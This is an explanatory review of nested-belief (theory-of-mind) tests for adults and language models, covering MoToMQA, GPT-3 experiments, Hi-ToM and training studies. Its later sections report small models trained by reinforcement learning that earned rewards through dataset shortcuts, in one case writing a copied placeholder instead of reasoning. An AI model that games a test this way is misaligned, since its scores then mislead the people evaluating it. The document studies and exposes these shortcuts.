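# Higher-order theory of mind in large language models: what the tests of nested beliefs show

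## What a nested belief is, and how deeply adults can follow one

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel. Psychologists began studying it in the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then in young children, and many of them call it mindreading. Higher-order theory of mind is this ability applied to mental states nested inside other mental states, as in "I think you believe she knows". Bluffing and following the plot of *Othello* both seem to need it. Researchers have also put nested questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with conflicting results. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that OpenAI's GPT-4 does about as well as adults, and better at the deepest level. On Hi-ToM, a 2023 test with computer-generated stories, models'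 accuracy fell steeply as the beliefs became more deeply nested. Psychologists disagree about how well adults do, which makes it hard to judge how impressive it is to match them.

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character misses a change and so holds an outdated belief. In the best-known version, which Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues devised in 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally believes it is.

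A small change makes the story second-order. Suppose Sally peeps through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble, and Anne does not notice. Sally now knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks Sally thinks it is still in the basket. The story becomes third-order if Anne does see Sally at the keyhole, but Sally does not realize it. Sally then knows the marble is in the box, and Anne knows that Sally knows. Only the third-order question (where does Sally think Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is?) has the basket as its answer.

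In that last version, following only some of the nested beliefs gives the wrong answer, because every shorter question leads to the box. This depends on the story rather than the wording of the question. If Sally and Anne had moved the marble together, the answer to the same third-order question, and to every shorter one, would be "the box".

### Two ways of counting

The order of a question is the number of nested mental states in it, not counting the respondent's own. "Where does Ann think Bob thinks the key is?" is second-order. Studies of children mostly count this way. Most studies of adults also count the respondent's mental state, which makes every order one higher, so "I think that Mary thinks" is second-order. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) point out this inconsistency in a footnote to *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*.

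Street and colleagues, most of them at Google, count the way studies of adults do in their test, the Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question and Answer (MoToMQA), which consists of true/false statements about short stories. They also call their counts "orders", but this report calls them "levels" to avoid confusion. Subtracting one should turn a level into an order, but You, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that this is not enough for the two deepest levels. The levels count every mental-state verb in a statement, even when two verbs are in clauses joined by a word like "and" and neither is nested inside the other.

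| MoToMQA level | Order after subtracting the respondent | Order as You and colleagues count it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 to 4 |

Level 6 of Street and colleagues' test is at most fourth-order in Hi-ToM's terms, as the right-hand column shows. Hi-ToM's own questions stop at fourth order, so the test goes no deeper than Hi-ToM, although Street and colleagues describe it as going one order deeper.

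### Four orders, or seven?

MoToMQA takes its format from the Imposing Memory Task, a test for adults that the psychologists Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall introduced in 1998. Dunbar also co-wrote the Google study. Participants hear short stories about complicated everyday social situations, then answer questions about who thinks what, mixed with questions that test only memory for the facts.

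*The lazy mindreader* (van Duijn, 2016) examines a later version of the test item by item. In one story from that version, Sam needs a tax disc for his car and asks his colleague Henry, the office prankster, where the post office is. Henry sends him to Elm Street, but the post office has moved, and Sam reaches the new one after closing time. He wonders whether Henry tricked him. Another colleague, Pete, thinks Henry didn't. The first statement about the story is "Sam wanted to buy a stamp" (first-order, false), and a later one is "Henry knew Sam believed he knew where the Post Office was" (third-order, true). The last statements, meant to be fifth-order, are about what Pete wanted Sam to know about Henry's intentions.

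Kinderman and colleagues (1998) tested 77 undergraduates, who chose between two statements each time. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) report in *Does reading words help you to read minds?* that accuracy fell from 85% at level 4 to below 50% at level 5, while accuracy on the memory questions stayed above 90% up to level 6. Guessing between two statements yields 50%, so the students did no better than chance at level 5. As van Duijn notes, the 1998 paper doesn't count the respondent as a level. Most later adult studies do, and would put the same fall between levels 5 and 6. The common claim that adults manage "five orders of intentionality" fits this result if the respondent is counted too.

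O'Grady and colleagues doubted that the test measured what it was meant to. Dunbar sent them the questions, and they went through all 50 that concerned mental states. Seven had no answer that a reader could find in the story or reasonably infer from it. Another 13 had what they call broken chains. In one, meant to be fourth-order, Simon imagines that Betty wants to marry Edward but that Edward wants to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. That makes four mental-state verbs, but the nesting never goes deeper than two, and a respondent can check the claims one at a time. (MoToMQA's upper levels count verbs in the same way.)

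O'Grady and colleagues then wrote four stories with mental states nested up to seventh order and tested 66 students in Edinburgh. The students watched each story on video, either acted out or narrated, as often as they liked. They then picked which of two short clips fitted the story, so guessing would again yield 50%. They got about 90% right, with no detectable drop from first order to seventh, though their confidence fell as the mental states nested deeper. They did just as well on control questions about chains of other relations, such as somebody's supervisor's boss's assistant. O'Grady and colleagues compare mindreading to vision, which is easy to do even though it is complicated to describe. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with written text and also found that people scored above chance at seventh order.

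Students see both options in a pair, and the difference between them can reveal the correct one. Van Duijn's best example is a question at the top of the scale. Both options include a long chain about who knows of Elaine's crush on Bernard, but one ends with Lauren asking Stephen out and the other with Lauren not asking him. A student just needs to know which of these Megan wants, which takes only first-order reasoning, and in the acted version Megan announces her plan in the last line of the story. Some better pairs differ only in whether Stephen "knows" or "doesn't know" something, and van Duijn accepts that these make people process the whole chain. But a score of 90% over all the questions doesn't show how well students did on each kind of pair.

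### Stopping partway along the chain

Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, found it odd that people score highly on deep questions, since people rarely go beyond one or two steps of nesting in grammar and in strategic games. The number of possibilities also grows quickly with depth. With A characters, L things each of them might believe, and R orders, they count AL × (AL − L)^(R−1) combinations. The first layer offers AL possibilities, and each further layer multiplies them by the number of other characters times the number of beliefs. Two people and two hiding places give 4 combinations at first order and 64 at fifth, while three people and two possible beliefs give 393,216 at ninth. Nobody has to run through all of these to answer one question, and Wilson and colleagues concede that earlier researchers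 may never have meant to claim that people do. This leaves open how people get the answers right.

They suggest that people may use a partial-chain shortcut, answering a nested question correctly after following only some of its layers. They illustrate this with a question from a 2017 version of the task by Oesch and Dunbar. Frank, Betty and Brian share a house. Betty and Brian send Frank to the supermarket with a list, and Betty insists on free-range or organic produce. Frank leaves the list at home and worries that Brian will shout at him. Participants then judge a ninth-order statement, which is false, about what Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think, and so on down to Betty's wish about the shopping.

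A respondent who can't follow the whole chain may still follow part of it. Starting from the front, they can ask whether Frank realised that he should buy free-range food (true), then whether he realised that Betty wanted him to (false, by the answer key), and so on, with eight possible places to stop before the ninth layer. Starting from the back, with Betty's wish, there are eight more. Of these 16 partial chains, 14 give "false", the same answer as the full chain, and the two exceptions are the single-step chains. A respondent who follows at least two layers from either end therefore scores the point for following nine, as do half of those who guess.

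Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions that Oesch and Dunbar and O'Grady and colleagues had used. To see how much this mattered, they wrote stories in which stopping early leads to a wrong answer. In the Garden story, a boy's drawing travels around the house and garden while his relatives come and go, each of them missing some of the moves. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. There are seven options, and each wrong one matches a place to stop:

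| What the respondent works out | Answer |
|---|---|
| What Gran thinks | the study |
| What Dad thinks Gran thinks | the kitchen |
| The last three layers | under the car |
| The last four layers | behind a bush |
| What Peter thinks | the bedroom |
| What Peter thinks Mary thinks | the living room |
| All five layers | the little box |

The block is imperfect because someone who starts with Peter and follows three or four layers also reaches the little box, so two of the eight partial chains still earn a point. Wilson and colleagues could not fix this without making the stories much longer.

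Their first study recruited 76 people in Britain online and analysed the answers of 66. Everyone read two stories from the 2017 task and then two revised ones, each with one fifth-order question and seven options, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The story stayed on the screen, which removed most of the memory load. People chose the right answer 80% of the time on the original stories and 17% of the time on the revised ones. Half of the participants were offered a $4 bonus for a perfect score, which made no significant difference. In one of the original stories, a reader who follows any part of the chain of beliefs reaches the same answer as one who follows all of it, so it is hard to say what the 80% measures.

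Everyone had seen the original stories first, which might have confused them. The second study therefore used only the revised stories, with 74 new people, of whom 60 were included in the analysis. Thirty of them were offered no bonus and got 15% right, no better than guessing. The other 30 could earn £10 for a perfect score. Their instructions urged them to take their time and use pen and paper, and before each fifth-order question they worked through first- to fourth-order questions, starting from the innermost belief. This group got 45% right. On the Garden story 19 of the 30 were right, but on the other story only 8 were, which is within the range of guessing. The study cannot separate the effects of the money, the encouragement and the step-by-step method.

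The revised stories have five characters where the originals have four, and even the well-paid group made some mistakes on second-order questions, which many five- and six-year-olds answer correctly in simpler stories. So some of the fall from 80% to 17% probably comes from crowded plots rather than from depth itself. Length does not explain the fall, because the Garden story and its question run to 298 words, against 289 and 290 for the originals, and people without help did no better than chance on it in both studies. The samples are small, and Wilson and colleagues did not preregister either study, but the 63-point gap could shrink a lot and still be large.

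The older tests still have some value. People who score higher on them tend to have larger circles of friends, so the scores reflect something social. Wilson and colleagues also allow that people may take such shortcuts in real life too, since following part of the chain may be enough for much of social life. But the older scores don't support the claim that most adults can follow five nested beliefs, let alone seven.

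The same goes for any claim that a language model performs at "adult level". In Wilson and colleagues' first study, the same 66 people answered two sets of questions of the same nominal order. They scored 80% when the shortcut was available and 17% when the story blocked it. A model that scores 80% on the first kind of question has matched adults, but both may have answered without following five layers. On the second kind, a model could beat unaided adults and still get most answers wrong. MoToMQA belongs to the older family of tests. Street and colleagues based it on the Imposing Memory Task and adopted the amendments from Oesch and Dunbar's 2017 version, which is also the source of the question about Frank's shopping.

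## The Google study that found adult-level performance

Street and colleagues posted their study online in May 2024, and *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* published a revised version in January 2026. They tested Google's LaMDA, PaLM, and Flan-PaLM (PaLM with extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) in February 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. All five language models are long out of date.

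For MoToMQA, Street and colleagues wrote seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as marital infidelity, a death and competition at work. Each story has three to five characters and comes with 20 statements to judge true or false. Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each level from 2 to 6. The other ten are about facts and get longer in the same steps, from two simple claims to six. The factual statements serve as a control, because someone who gets the facts right but the mental states wrong has probably understood the story. The full test has 70 statements of each kind.

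The human scores come from an online survey in April 2023, with 29,259 responses from people in the UK whose first language was English. Each person read one story and judged one statement, so nobody could get better with practice. Some people could see the story while they answered, and others answered from memory. In a pilot with 1,440 people, Street and colleagues had found 17 statements that people often got wrong. They decided 15 of these were ambiguous, and reworded 14 statements and one story.

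A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The researchers used the probabilities of "true" and "false" to determine each model's answer, adding up three capitalisations of each word, instead of having the model write an answer out. Suppose a model gives "True" 50%, "true" 10% and "False" 20%, with the rest going to other words. The two versions of "true" have 60 of the 80 percentage points given to either answer, or 75%, so the model's answer is "true". Each model judged every statement four times, under two sets of instructions, each with the options in both orders ("true or false", "false or true"). Each model therefore gave 56 answers per level and 280 in total.

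The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Street and colleagues report. Guessing would yield 50%.

| Statements | Humans | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 54 |
| Level 3 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 52 |
| Level 4 | 82 | 73 | 79 | 59 | 57 |
| Level 5 | 98 | 82 | 77 | 61 | 59 |
| Level 6 | 82 | 93 | 71 | 57 | 41 |
| All mental-state statements | 90.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 59.3 | 52.5 |
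| All factual statements | 97.5 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 59.6 | 62.9 |

LaMDA answered "true" every time and so got exactly half right. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on questions about mental states, and PaLM did only slightly better. Overall, humans did significantly better than Flan-PaLM, but their scores did not differ significantly from GPT-4's.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM's low scores are little evidence about their theory of mind, because both models did badly on the factual questions too. GPT-3.5 got 63% of them right and PaLM got 60%, when guessing would get about 50%. Street and colleagues overstate these results when they write that the two models "performed well on factual tasks". Both models were also sensitive to the order of the options. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when "true" came first and 47% when it came second. The two models seem to have had trouble with true/false questions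 in general.

This also affects what the study can show about training. PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and differ only in Flan-PaLM's extra training. Street and colleagues suggest that a model may need both this kind of training and a size above GPT-3.5's to do well on theory of mind. But Flan-PaLM beat PaLM by 25 points on questions about mental states and by 34 on questions about facts, so perhaps the extra training mostly taught it how to answer questions.

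### The lead at level 6

The best-known result comes from the abstract, where Street and colleagues write that GPT-4 "exceeds adult performance on 6th order inferences". At level 6, GPT-4 got 52 of the 56 answers right and humans got 46, but the researchers' own test found no significant difference. They don't give the p-value, which must be between about 0.07 and 0.18 given these totals, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

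Even that overstates the evidence, because the 56 answers come from only 14 statements. GPT-4's answers hardly depended on the condition. It answered "true" equally often whichever option came first, and it scored 88% with one set of instructions and 89% with the other. If it got a statement wrong once, it probably got it wrong most of the time, so the gap of six answers could come from two statements.

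The human lead at level 5 is significant by the same test (p = 0.012), but it is also based on only 14 statements. GPT-4 got ten answers wrong at that level and humans got one wrong, so the gap could come from three statements.

The same problem affects the pattern across levels. On earlier tests of this kind, people usually did worse as the mental states nested deeper. Here they did best at level 5, and GPT-4 did worst at level 4 and then recovered. Street and colleagues speculate that a new mental process comes "online" in people at level 5, and that GPT-4 may have learned the pattern from human writing. They doubt that the statements caused it, because Flan-PaLM's scores keep falling after level 4. But a few confusing statements at one level would be enough to produce such a dip, and they might not confuse both models.

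### A score for crowds

Each model gave one answer per statement and condition. To get the same from people, Street and colleagues took a majority vote, so the human scores don't measure the accuracy of a typical adult. The 29,259 responses cover 560 combinations of statement and condition, or about 52 votes for each.

A majority is usually right far more often than its individual members. If 51 people judge a statement independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, the majority will still be right about 93% of the time. A crowd can therefore score above 90% on statements that many of its members get wrong.

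Voting can also lower the score, because a statement that 45% of people get right will usually count as a failure. The published 90.4% is consistent with individual accuracy anywhere from about 45% to 95%. The low end is unrealistic, since it would mean that nearly every vote was almost tied, but the true figure could easily be 75% or 85%. Street and colleagues don't report it in the article or the preprint's appendix, but anyone could calculate it from the survey data they posted on the website Kaggle.

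GPT-4's result is in one way more impressive for this, because it roughly tied with a vote of about 50 people and so may well have beaten most of them individually. But the models always had the story in front of them, while many of the people answered from memory. The human majority was right 92.1% of the time with the story in view and 88.6% from memory, although that difference was not significant either.

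The majority's errors at level 6 are also a little suspicious. In 10 of the 56 votes, at least half of the voters disagreed with the answer key. They may have lost track of who thinks what, but some statements may also have been ambiguous. Most of the badly answered statements in the pilot turned out to be ambiguous, and O'Grady and colleagues had found questions without a clear answer in the older test. If some ambiguous statements survived the pilot, part of GPT-4's lead is just agreement with the key's interpretation of them.

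### What the authors concluded, and how the wording changed

Street and colleagues argue that GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM did more than exploit superficial patterns in text. The researchers wrote the stories themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Street and colleagues think deeply nested mental states are rare in training text. Both models also understood the facts of the stories and gave much the same answers when the instructions or the order of the options changed.

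This is good evidence against memorisation and against a bias towards whichever option comes first, but much weaker evidence that the models followed every layer of a statement. A partial-chain shortcut works just as well on a new story as on an old one, and it doesn't depend on whether "true" or "false" comes first. The factual statements can't reveal it either, because they string claims together without nesting them. You et al. later audited the statements and found that none above level 3 draws on a separate event in the story for each layer.

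In the preprint's abstract, Street and colleagues claimed more than their data showed, writing that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM" (theory of mind). They dropped that phrase from the journal version and say only that the linguistic abilities of large models "may support more complex ToM inferences". They made similar changes elsewhere. In the preprint's conclusion, they wrote that the two best models "exhibit higher-order ToM" at or slightly below adult level, but in the journal version they wrote that the models exhibit *performance on MoToMQA tasks* at that level. They kept the title and the claim about level 6.

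The journal version also lists more caveats. Street and colleagues point out that judging statements about characters in a story is different from keeping track of people in a conversation. Their test is small and only in English, and they did not examine how the models arrived at their answers. They draw no strong conclusion about whether the models have theory of mind. The researchers initially kept the stories private to keep them out of training data, but have now published them in a supplement, so a newer model may score high because it has already seen them.

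### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

One reason for the softer wording is a wider dispute about what it means for a model to have theory of mind. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They use multiplication as an analogy. A machine that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as someone who can multiply, but only for pairs of numbers that are in the table.

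Hu and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement about language models. Researchers who report success, including Street and colleagues, mostly compare answers. Sceptics mostly alter a familiar test and look for errors that would reveal a different method. In one example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Several models correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate, but they made the same prediction when the bag was transparent and Sam could see the popcorn.

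Hu and colleagues side with those who care about the computation, but they warn sceptics that altered stories are often more complicated, so a model may fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. People also do worse on some of these stories. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on the same material, instead of assuming they would get everything right, and adding controls for the other demands of the task.

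In the journal version, Street and colleagues accept that their results concern only the models' answers. They add that it would be wrong to deny that a model has an ability merely because it works differently from a human mind, as long as its method is general and robust. This seems right, and human reasoning may be the wrong standard for nested beliefs. If adults often stop partway along the chain of beliefs, as Wilson and colleagues suspect, a model that did the same would match both their answers and their method without following every layer.

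### GPT-3 and the fifth order

An older OpenAI model, GPT-3, did very differently on another test. Jones and colleagues used the four stories by O'Grady and colleagues, with questions from first to seventh order. They tested people first, partly to check whether seeing two options side by side gives the answer away. Some of the 117 students they analysed chose between two continuations of the story, as in the original experiment, while the others judged whether a single continuation fitted.

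The students got 85% of mental-state questions right with two options and 81% with one, so comparing options helped only a little. Both groups stayed above chance up to seventh order. Unlike O'Grady and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that accuracy on these questions fell with depth. They conclude that people were not relying on shortcuts, but showing a single option only blocks shortcuts that depend on comparing options, and someone who sees one continuation can still follow just part of the chain.

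Jones and colleagues measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each of the two continuations, and corrected for the probability it assigned to each without the story. An answer counted as correct if the right continuation had the higher corrected probability. From first to fourth order, GPT-3 got 86% right and people got 87%. From fifth order on, it did no better than chance. Over all seven orders it scored 73%, and 87% of the students did better.

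The control questions nest relations other than mental states just as deeply. GPT-3 stayed above 80% on them through seventh order, so long chains alone can't explain why it failed on the mental-state questions. MoToMQA has no such control, because its factual statements get longer but not more deeply nested.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 and people found the same questions hard. The correlation was only 0.14, which suggests that the model and people used different information even where their scores were similar. This study is small too, with 16 observations per order from four stories. GPT-3 got 75% right at second order, which was not enough to rule out guessing.

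The type of training also mattered here. GPT-3 with extra training on instructions scored 73%, while the same-sized version without it scored 65%. Van Duijn and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when they compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10. Some models trained on instructions beat the children, as Hu and colleagues report, but none without such training reached the children's level.

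A difference in method probably explains much of why GPT-3 could match people up to fourth order while the later GPT-3.5 was at chance on every level of MoToMQA. GPT-3 only had to assign the right continuation a higher probability, whereas GPT-3.5 had to answer "true" or "false", which it could barely do even for plain facts. GPT-4's success at level 6 also contrasts less with GPT-3's failure at fifth order than it seems to, because level 6 is at most fourth order. MoToMQA therefore never reaches the depth at which GPT-3 failed.

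## Hi-ToM: falling accuracy, and what training on the test revealed

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a script to generate every story and work out the answers, so its questions can nest beliefs to a chosen depth. The script draws five characters, one or more rooms, an object and some containers from fixed lists. The characters enter a room together and see where the object is. They then leave one at a time, and each may move the object before going. A story has one to three such chapters, with irrelevant lines such as "Benjamin saw a cat" mixed in. In half of the stories, characters also make false claims about the object after leaving, either publicly or privately to one listener.

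Each story comes with five questions. The zero-order question is where the object really is, and the first-order question is where one character thinks it is. Each later question adds another character's belief, up to the fourth-order question, "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?" The model picks from 15 containers, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

The prompt also lists the rules of the stories. Characters see everything in a room until they leave it. They can work out what someone else believes only if the two have shared a room or spoken. They tend to lie, but their lies don't change their own beliefs. A listener trusts a speaker who left the room after the listener did, and everyone knows the order in which people left. Everyone hears a public claim, but only the listener hears a private one. He and colleagues also assumed that speakers always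 expect their listeners to believe them. The models weren't shown this rule, and it can contradict the ones they were shown, because a speaker who left before the listener should know that the listener has no reason to trust them.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print a short story of this kind in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* Five people enter the TV room, where a tomato is in a red envelope, and leave in this order:

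| Who leaves | What they do first | Where the tomato is as they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ella | nothing | red envelope |
| Mila | moves the tomato | blue bathtub |
| Benjamin | nothing | blue bathtub |
| Gracie | moves the tomato | red bucket |
| William | moves the tomato | red envelope |

All five then go to the waiting room, where Benjamin privately tells Ella that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. Ella left before him, so she believes him. The answer to the first-order question about Ella is therefore the blue bathtub. Benjamin knows what he told her and that she has reason to trust him, so he thinks that Ella thinks the tomato is in the blue bathtub.

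The third-order question is where William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. William didn't hear the private conversation. As far as he knows, Ella still believes the tomato is where she saw it before she left, and Benjamin, who watched her go, knows this, so the answer is the red envelope. A model that drops William from the chain gets this wrong, but one that ignores everybody's beliefs gets it right, because the tomato really is in the red envelope.

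### The 2023 results

He and colleagues tested four models in 2023, all now obsolete. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across all five orders.

| Model | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Claude-instant | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| Guanaco | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.5 | 35.5 |

The largest drop was in joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answers every lower-order question about the same story correctly. It fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at fourth order. He et al. prefer this measure because a model that can't answer the lower-order questions should get the higher-order one right only by luck.

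Joint accuracy cannot rise with order, and it usually falls even if a model finds every order equally hard. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right at each order and its errors are independent. Its joint accuracy is 60% at order zero, 36% at first order, 22% at second, 13% at third and 8% at fourth, since 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. Real errors tend to occur together on the same difficult stories, which reduces the part of the fall caused by the metric but doesn't eliminate it.

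Ordinary accuracy fell too, though less far. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at order zero and still scored above 20% at fourth order, about three times what guessing would yield. He and colleagues write that under direct prompting Claude-instant and Guanaco instead scored around 50% at every order, although this is hard to reconcile with Guanaco's overall score of 33%.

False claims made the stories harder. With direct prompting, GPT-4 got 60% right on stories without them and 56% on stories with them. It also did better when the answer was the first or last container in the story, which suggests that it lost track of events in the middle.

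GPT-4's most telling mistake was to repeat its first-order answer when asked a higher-order question. At fourth order, 59.8% of its answers were the same as its first-order answer on that story, but only 22.2% of the correct answers were. At second order, the figures were 72.4% and 30.9%. This looks like the partial-chain shortcut that Wilson and colleagues suspected in people, except that here it usually led to a wrong answer. In 300 written explanations from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, He and colleagues also found cases where a model skipped the intermediate characters. Asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, one model gave the place where Jack had last seen it.

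He et al. concluded that chain-of-thought prompting barely helps, but their experiment was a poor test of this. In their published prompt, they told the model to think step by step, and then to "provide the answer first, and then explain it". A model that followed these instructions would answer before writing any reasoning.

### Two answer keys

The answers in the released test are also unreliable, although He et al. had checked the stories and answers by hand. Each of the 600 questions appears twice, once with each style of prompt, and You et al. found that 138 of them have different "correct" answers in the two versions. None of these conflicts are at order zero or first order, but there are 35 at second order, 48 at third and 55 at fourth, out of 120 questions at each order.

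Where the answer keys for the two versions conflict, at least one must be wrong, so someone who gives the same answer to both versions can score at most 88.5% on the full set. The maximum is 100% at the two lowest orders, 85% at second order, 80% at third and 77% at fourth. If He and colleagues graded the models with these keys, the keys produced part of the fall in accuracy. They would also have confounded the comparison of the two prompting styles, because each style had its own key.

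Newer models do much better. You et al. tested four of them in September 2026 with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-6 Sol got 80.3% right, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 70.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5%. These are overall scores, so they don't show how much accuracy still falls at higher orders. The best two models may be fairly close to the maximum, depending on which versions of the questions the scores cover.

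It is less clear whether the remaining errors reflect weak theory of mind. In *Mind Your Theory* (2025), Eitan Wagner and colleagues argue that Hi-ToM is difficult because it requires general reasoning. In real life, people first have to notice that someone else's beliefs matter and decide how deeply to follow them. The wording of a Hi-ToM question settles both, leaving a logic puzzle with stated rules.

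An experiment by You and colleagues fits this view. Each model recorded who saw or heard what, and an ordinary computer program answered the nested question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose from 62.5% to 87.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 70.6% to 87.6%. Those two models could evidently extract most of the information they needed from the stories, but had trouble combining it.

### Training small models on the test

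If Hi-ToM is a logic puzzle with a regular structure, a small model should be able to learn it. Lu and colleagues tested this on five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (0.5B to 7B), the numbers a model learns in training. They used He and colleagues' script to generate 3,000 new questions, kept all 600 fourth-order ones for testing, and trained the models on 2,000 of the others plus 1,200 questions from another test, ExploreToM.

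They compared two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out reasoning and an answer, and received a reward for the right format and the right answer, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the correct answer with no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of fourth-order questions that each model got right.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
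|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

Every trained model far outscored GPT-4o (46.2%) and DeepSeek-V3 (58.7%), which are much larger, on a depth of nesting that was absent from its training. (These scores can exceed the 77% maximum because they come from newly generated questions.)

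As reinforcement learning raised their scores, the models with 3B parameters or fewer wrote much less. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter. On the fourth-order question about the tomato that names Gracie before William, the 0.5B model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, but it still gave the right answer, the red envelope.

Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The term fits the two smallest models better than the 3B model, whose reasoning became shorter but got higher marks from GPT-4.1 than before training. The 7B models kept writing at length, and the long-context version's reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini answer fourth-order questions. GPT-4o-mini got 30.5% right by itself, 91.8% when it could read that reasoning, and 77.3% when it could read the reasoning without its conclusion.

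The supervised fine-tuning results cast more doubt on the test. Even the 0.5B model got 88% right after learning only to output answers. It may still have tracked the characters' beliefs, since a model can compute things it doesn't write down. But a high score on Hi-ToM doesn't require written reasoning about beliefs or a large model, and a rule learned from questions up to third order was enough to answer fourth-order questions.

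### When the deepest questions become the easiest

Sarangi and Salam (2025) looked more closely at what such training teaches in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained the 7B Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on different selections of Hi-ToM questions, using 900 each time, and tested it at each order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Orders in training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
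|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Before training, the model did worse on deeper questions. After training on the first three orders, it did best at fourth order, which it hadn't been trained on, and worst at first order. A model that works through the beliefs one by one has more chances to make a mistake when there are more of them, so its accuracy shouldn't rise with depth. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had learned some pattern in the stories that is more reliable for deeper questions.

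The way the script builds stories suggests what the pattern might be. In a story with one chapter and no claims, if Ella leaves first and Gracie later, Gracie thinks Ella believes the object is where Ella last saw it. Ella doesn't know about later moves, so she assumes Gracie believes it is there too. The answer is the same in both directions, and in longer chains it is still where the object was when the first of the *named* characters left.

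A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it includes the first person to leave 80% of the time, compared with 60% at third order, 40% at second and 20% at first. A model that ignored the names and always answered with the object's location when the first person left would therefore be more accurate at higher orders. It would be right slightly more often than these percentages, because sometimes nobody moves the object between departures. The model trained only on fourth-order questions came close to this pattern, scoring 35%, 53%, 73% and 86% from first to fourth order. This shortcut would also explain the drop at first order from 66% to 35%, but Sarangi and Salam did not test it, and longer stories and false claims complicate the calculation.

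The training helped little on two tests that use other kinds of text. On OpenToM, which has more natural stories written by a language model, the version trained on the first three orders got 59.9% right, compared with 59.2% before training. On FANToM, which uses conversations, its score fell from 27% to 18.5%. Lu and colleagues had seen large gains on ToMi, which was not part of their training, but its stories are also generated by a script and about moved objects.

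### Training without the shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that the training data is at fault, not reinforcement learning. They had a language model suggest simple rules for answering sample questions from eight tests, then coded the rules and tried them on other questions. Four of the tests had serious shortcuts, including ExploreToM and ToMi, and Hi-ToM was the worst. One rule was to answer with the object's location at the moment the "outermost agent" leaves the scene. It got 95% of Hi-ToM's questions right, and 99% of those at third and fourth order.

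Zhong and colleagues then trained models on four tests for which they had found no such rule. On OpenToM, a 7B model got 89% right after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, 83% after supervised fine-tuning, and 79% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they trained only on first-order questions and tested on second-order ones, the model scored 74% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, 65% after supervised fine-tuning, and 46% without training.

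This is decent evidence that reasoning helps when the data don't offer an easier way to earn the reward. The evidence that the skill transfers to other tests is weaker. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a test based on conversations, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, from 62% to 71%, but that test has known shortcuts. None of these results cover the deeper nesting that Hi-ToM is supposed to measure, because Zhong and colleagues found no data above second order without heavy shortcuts.

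### Do reasoning models do better?

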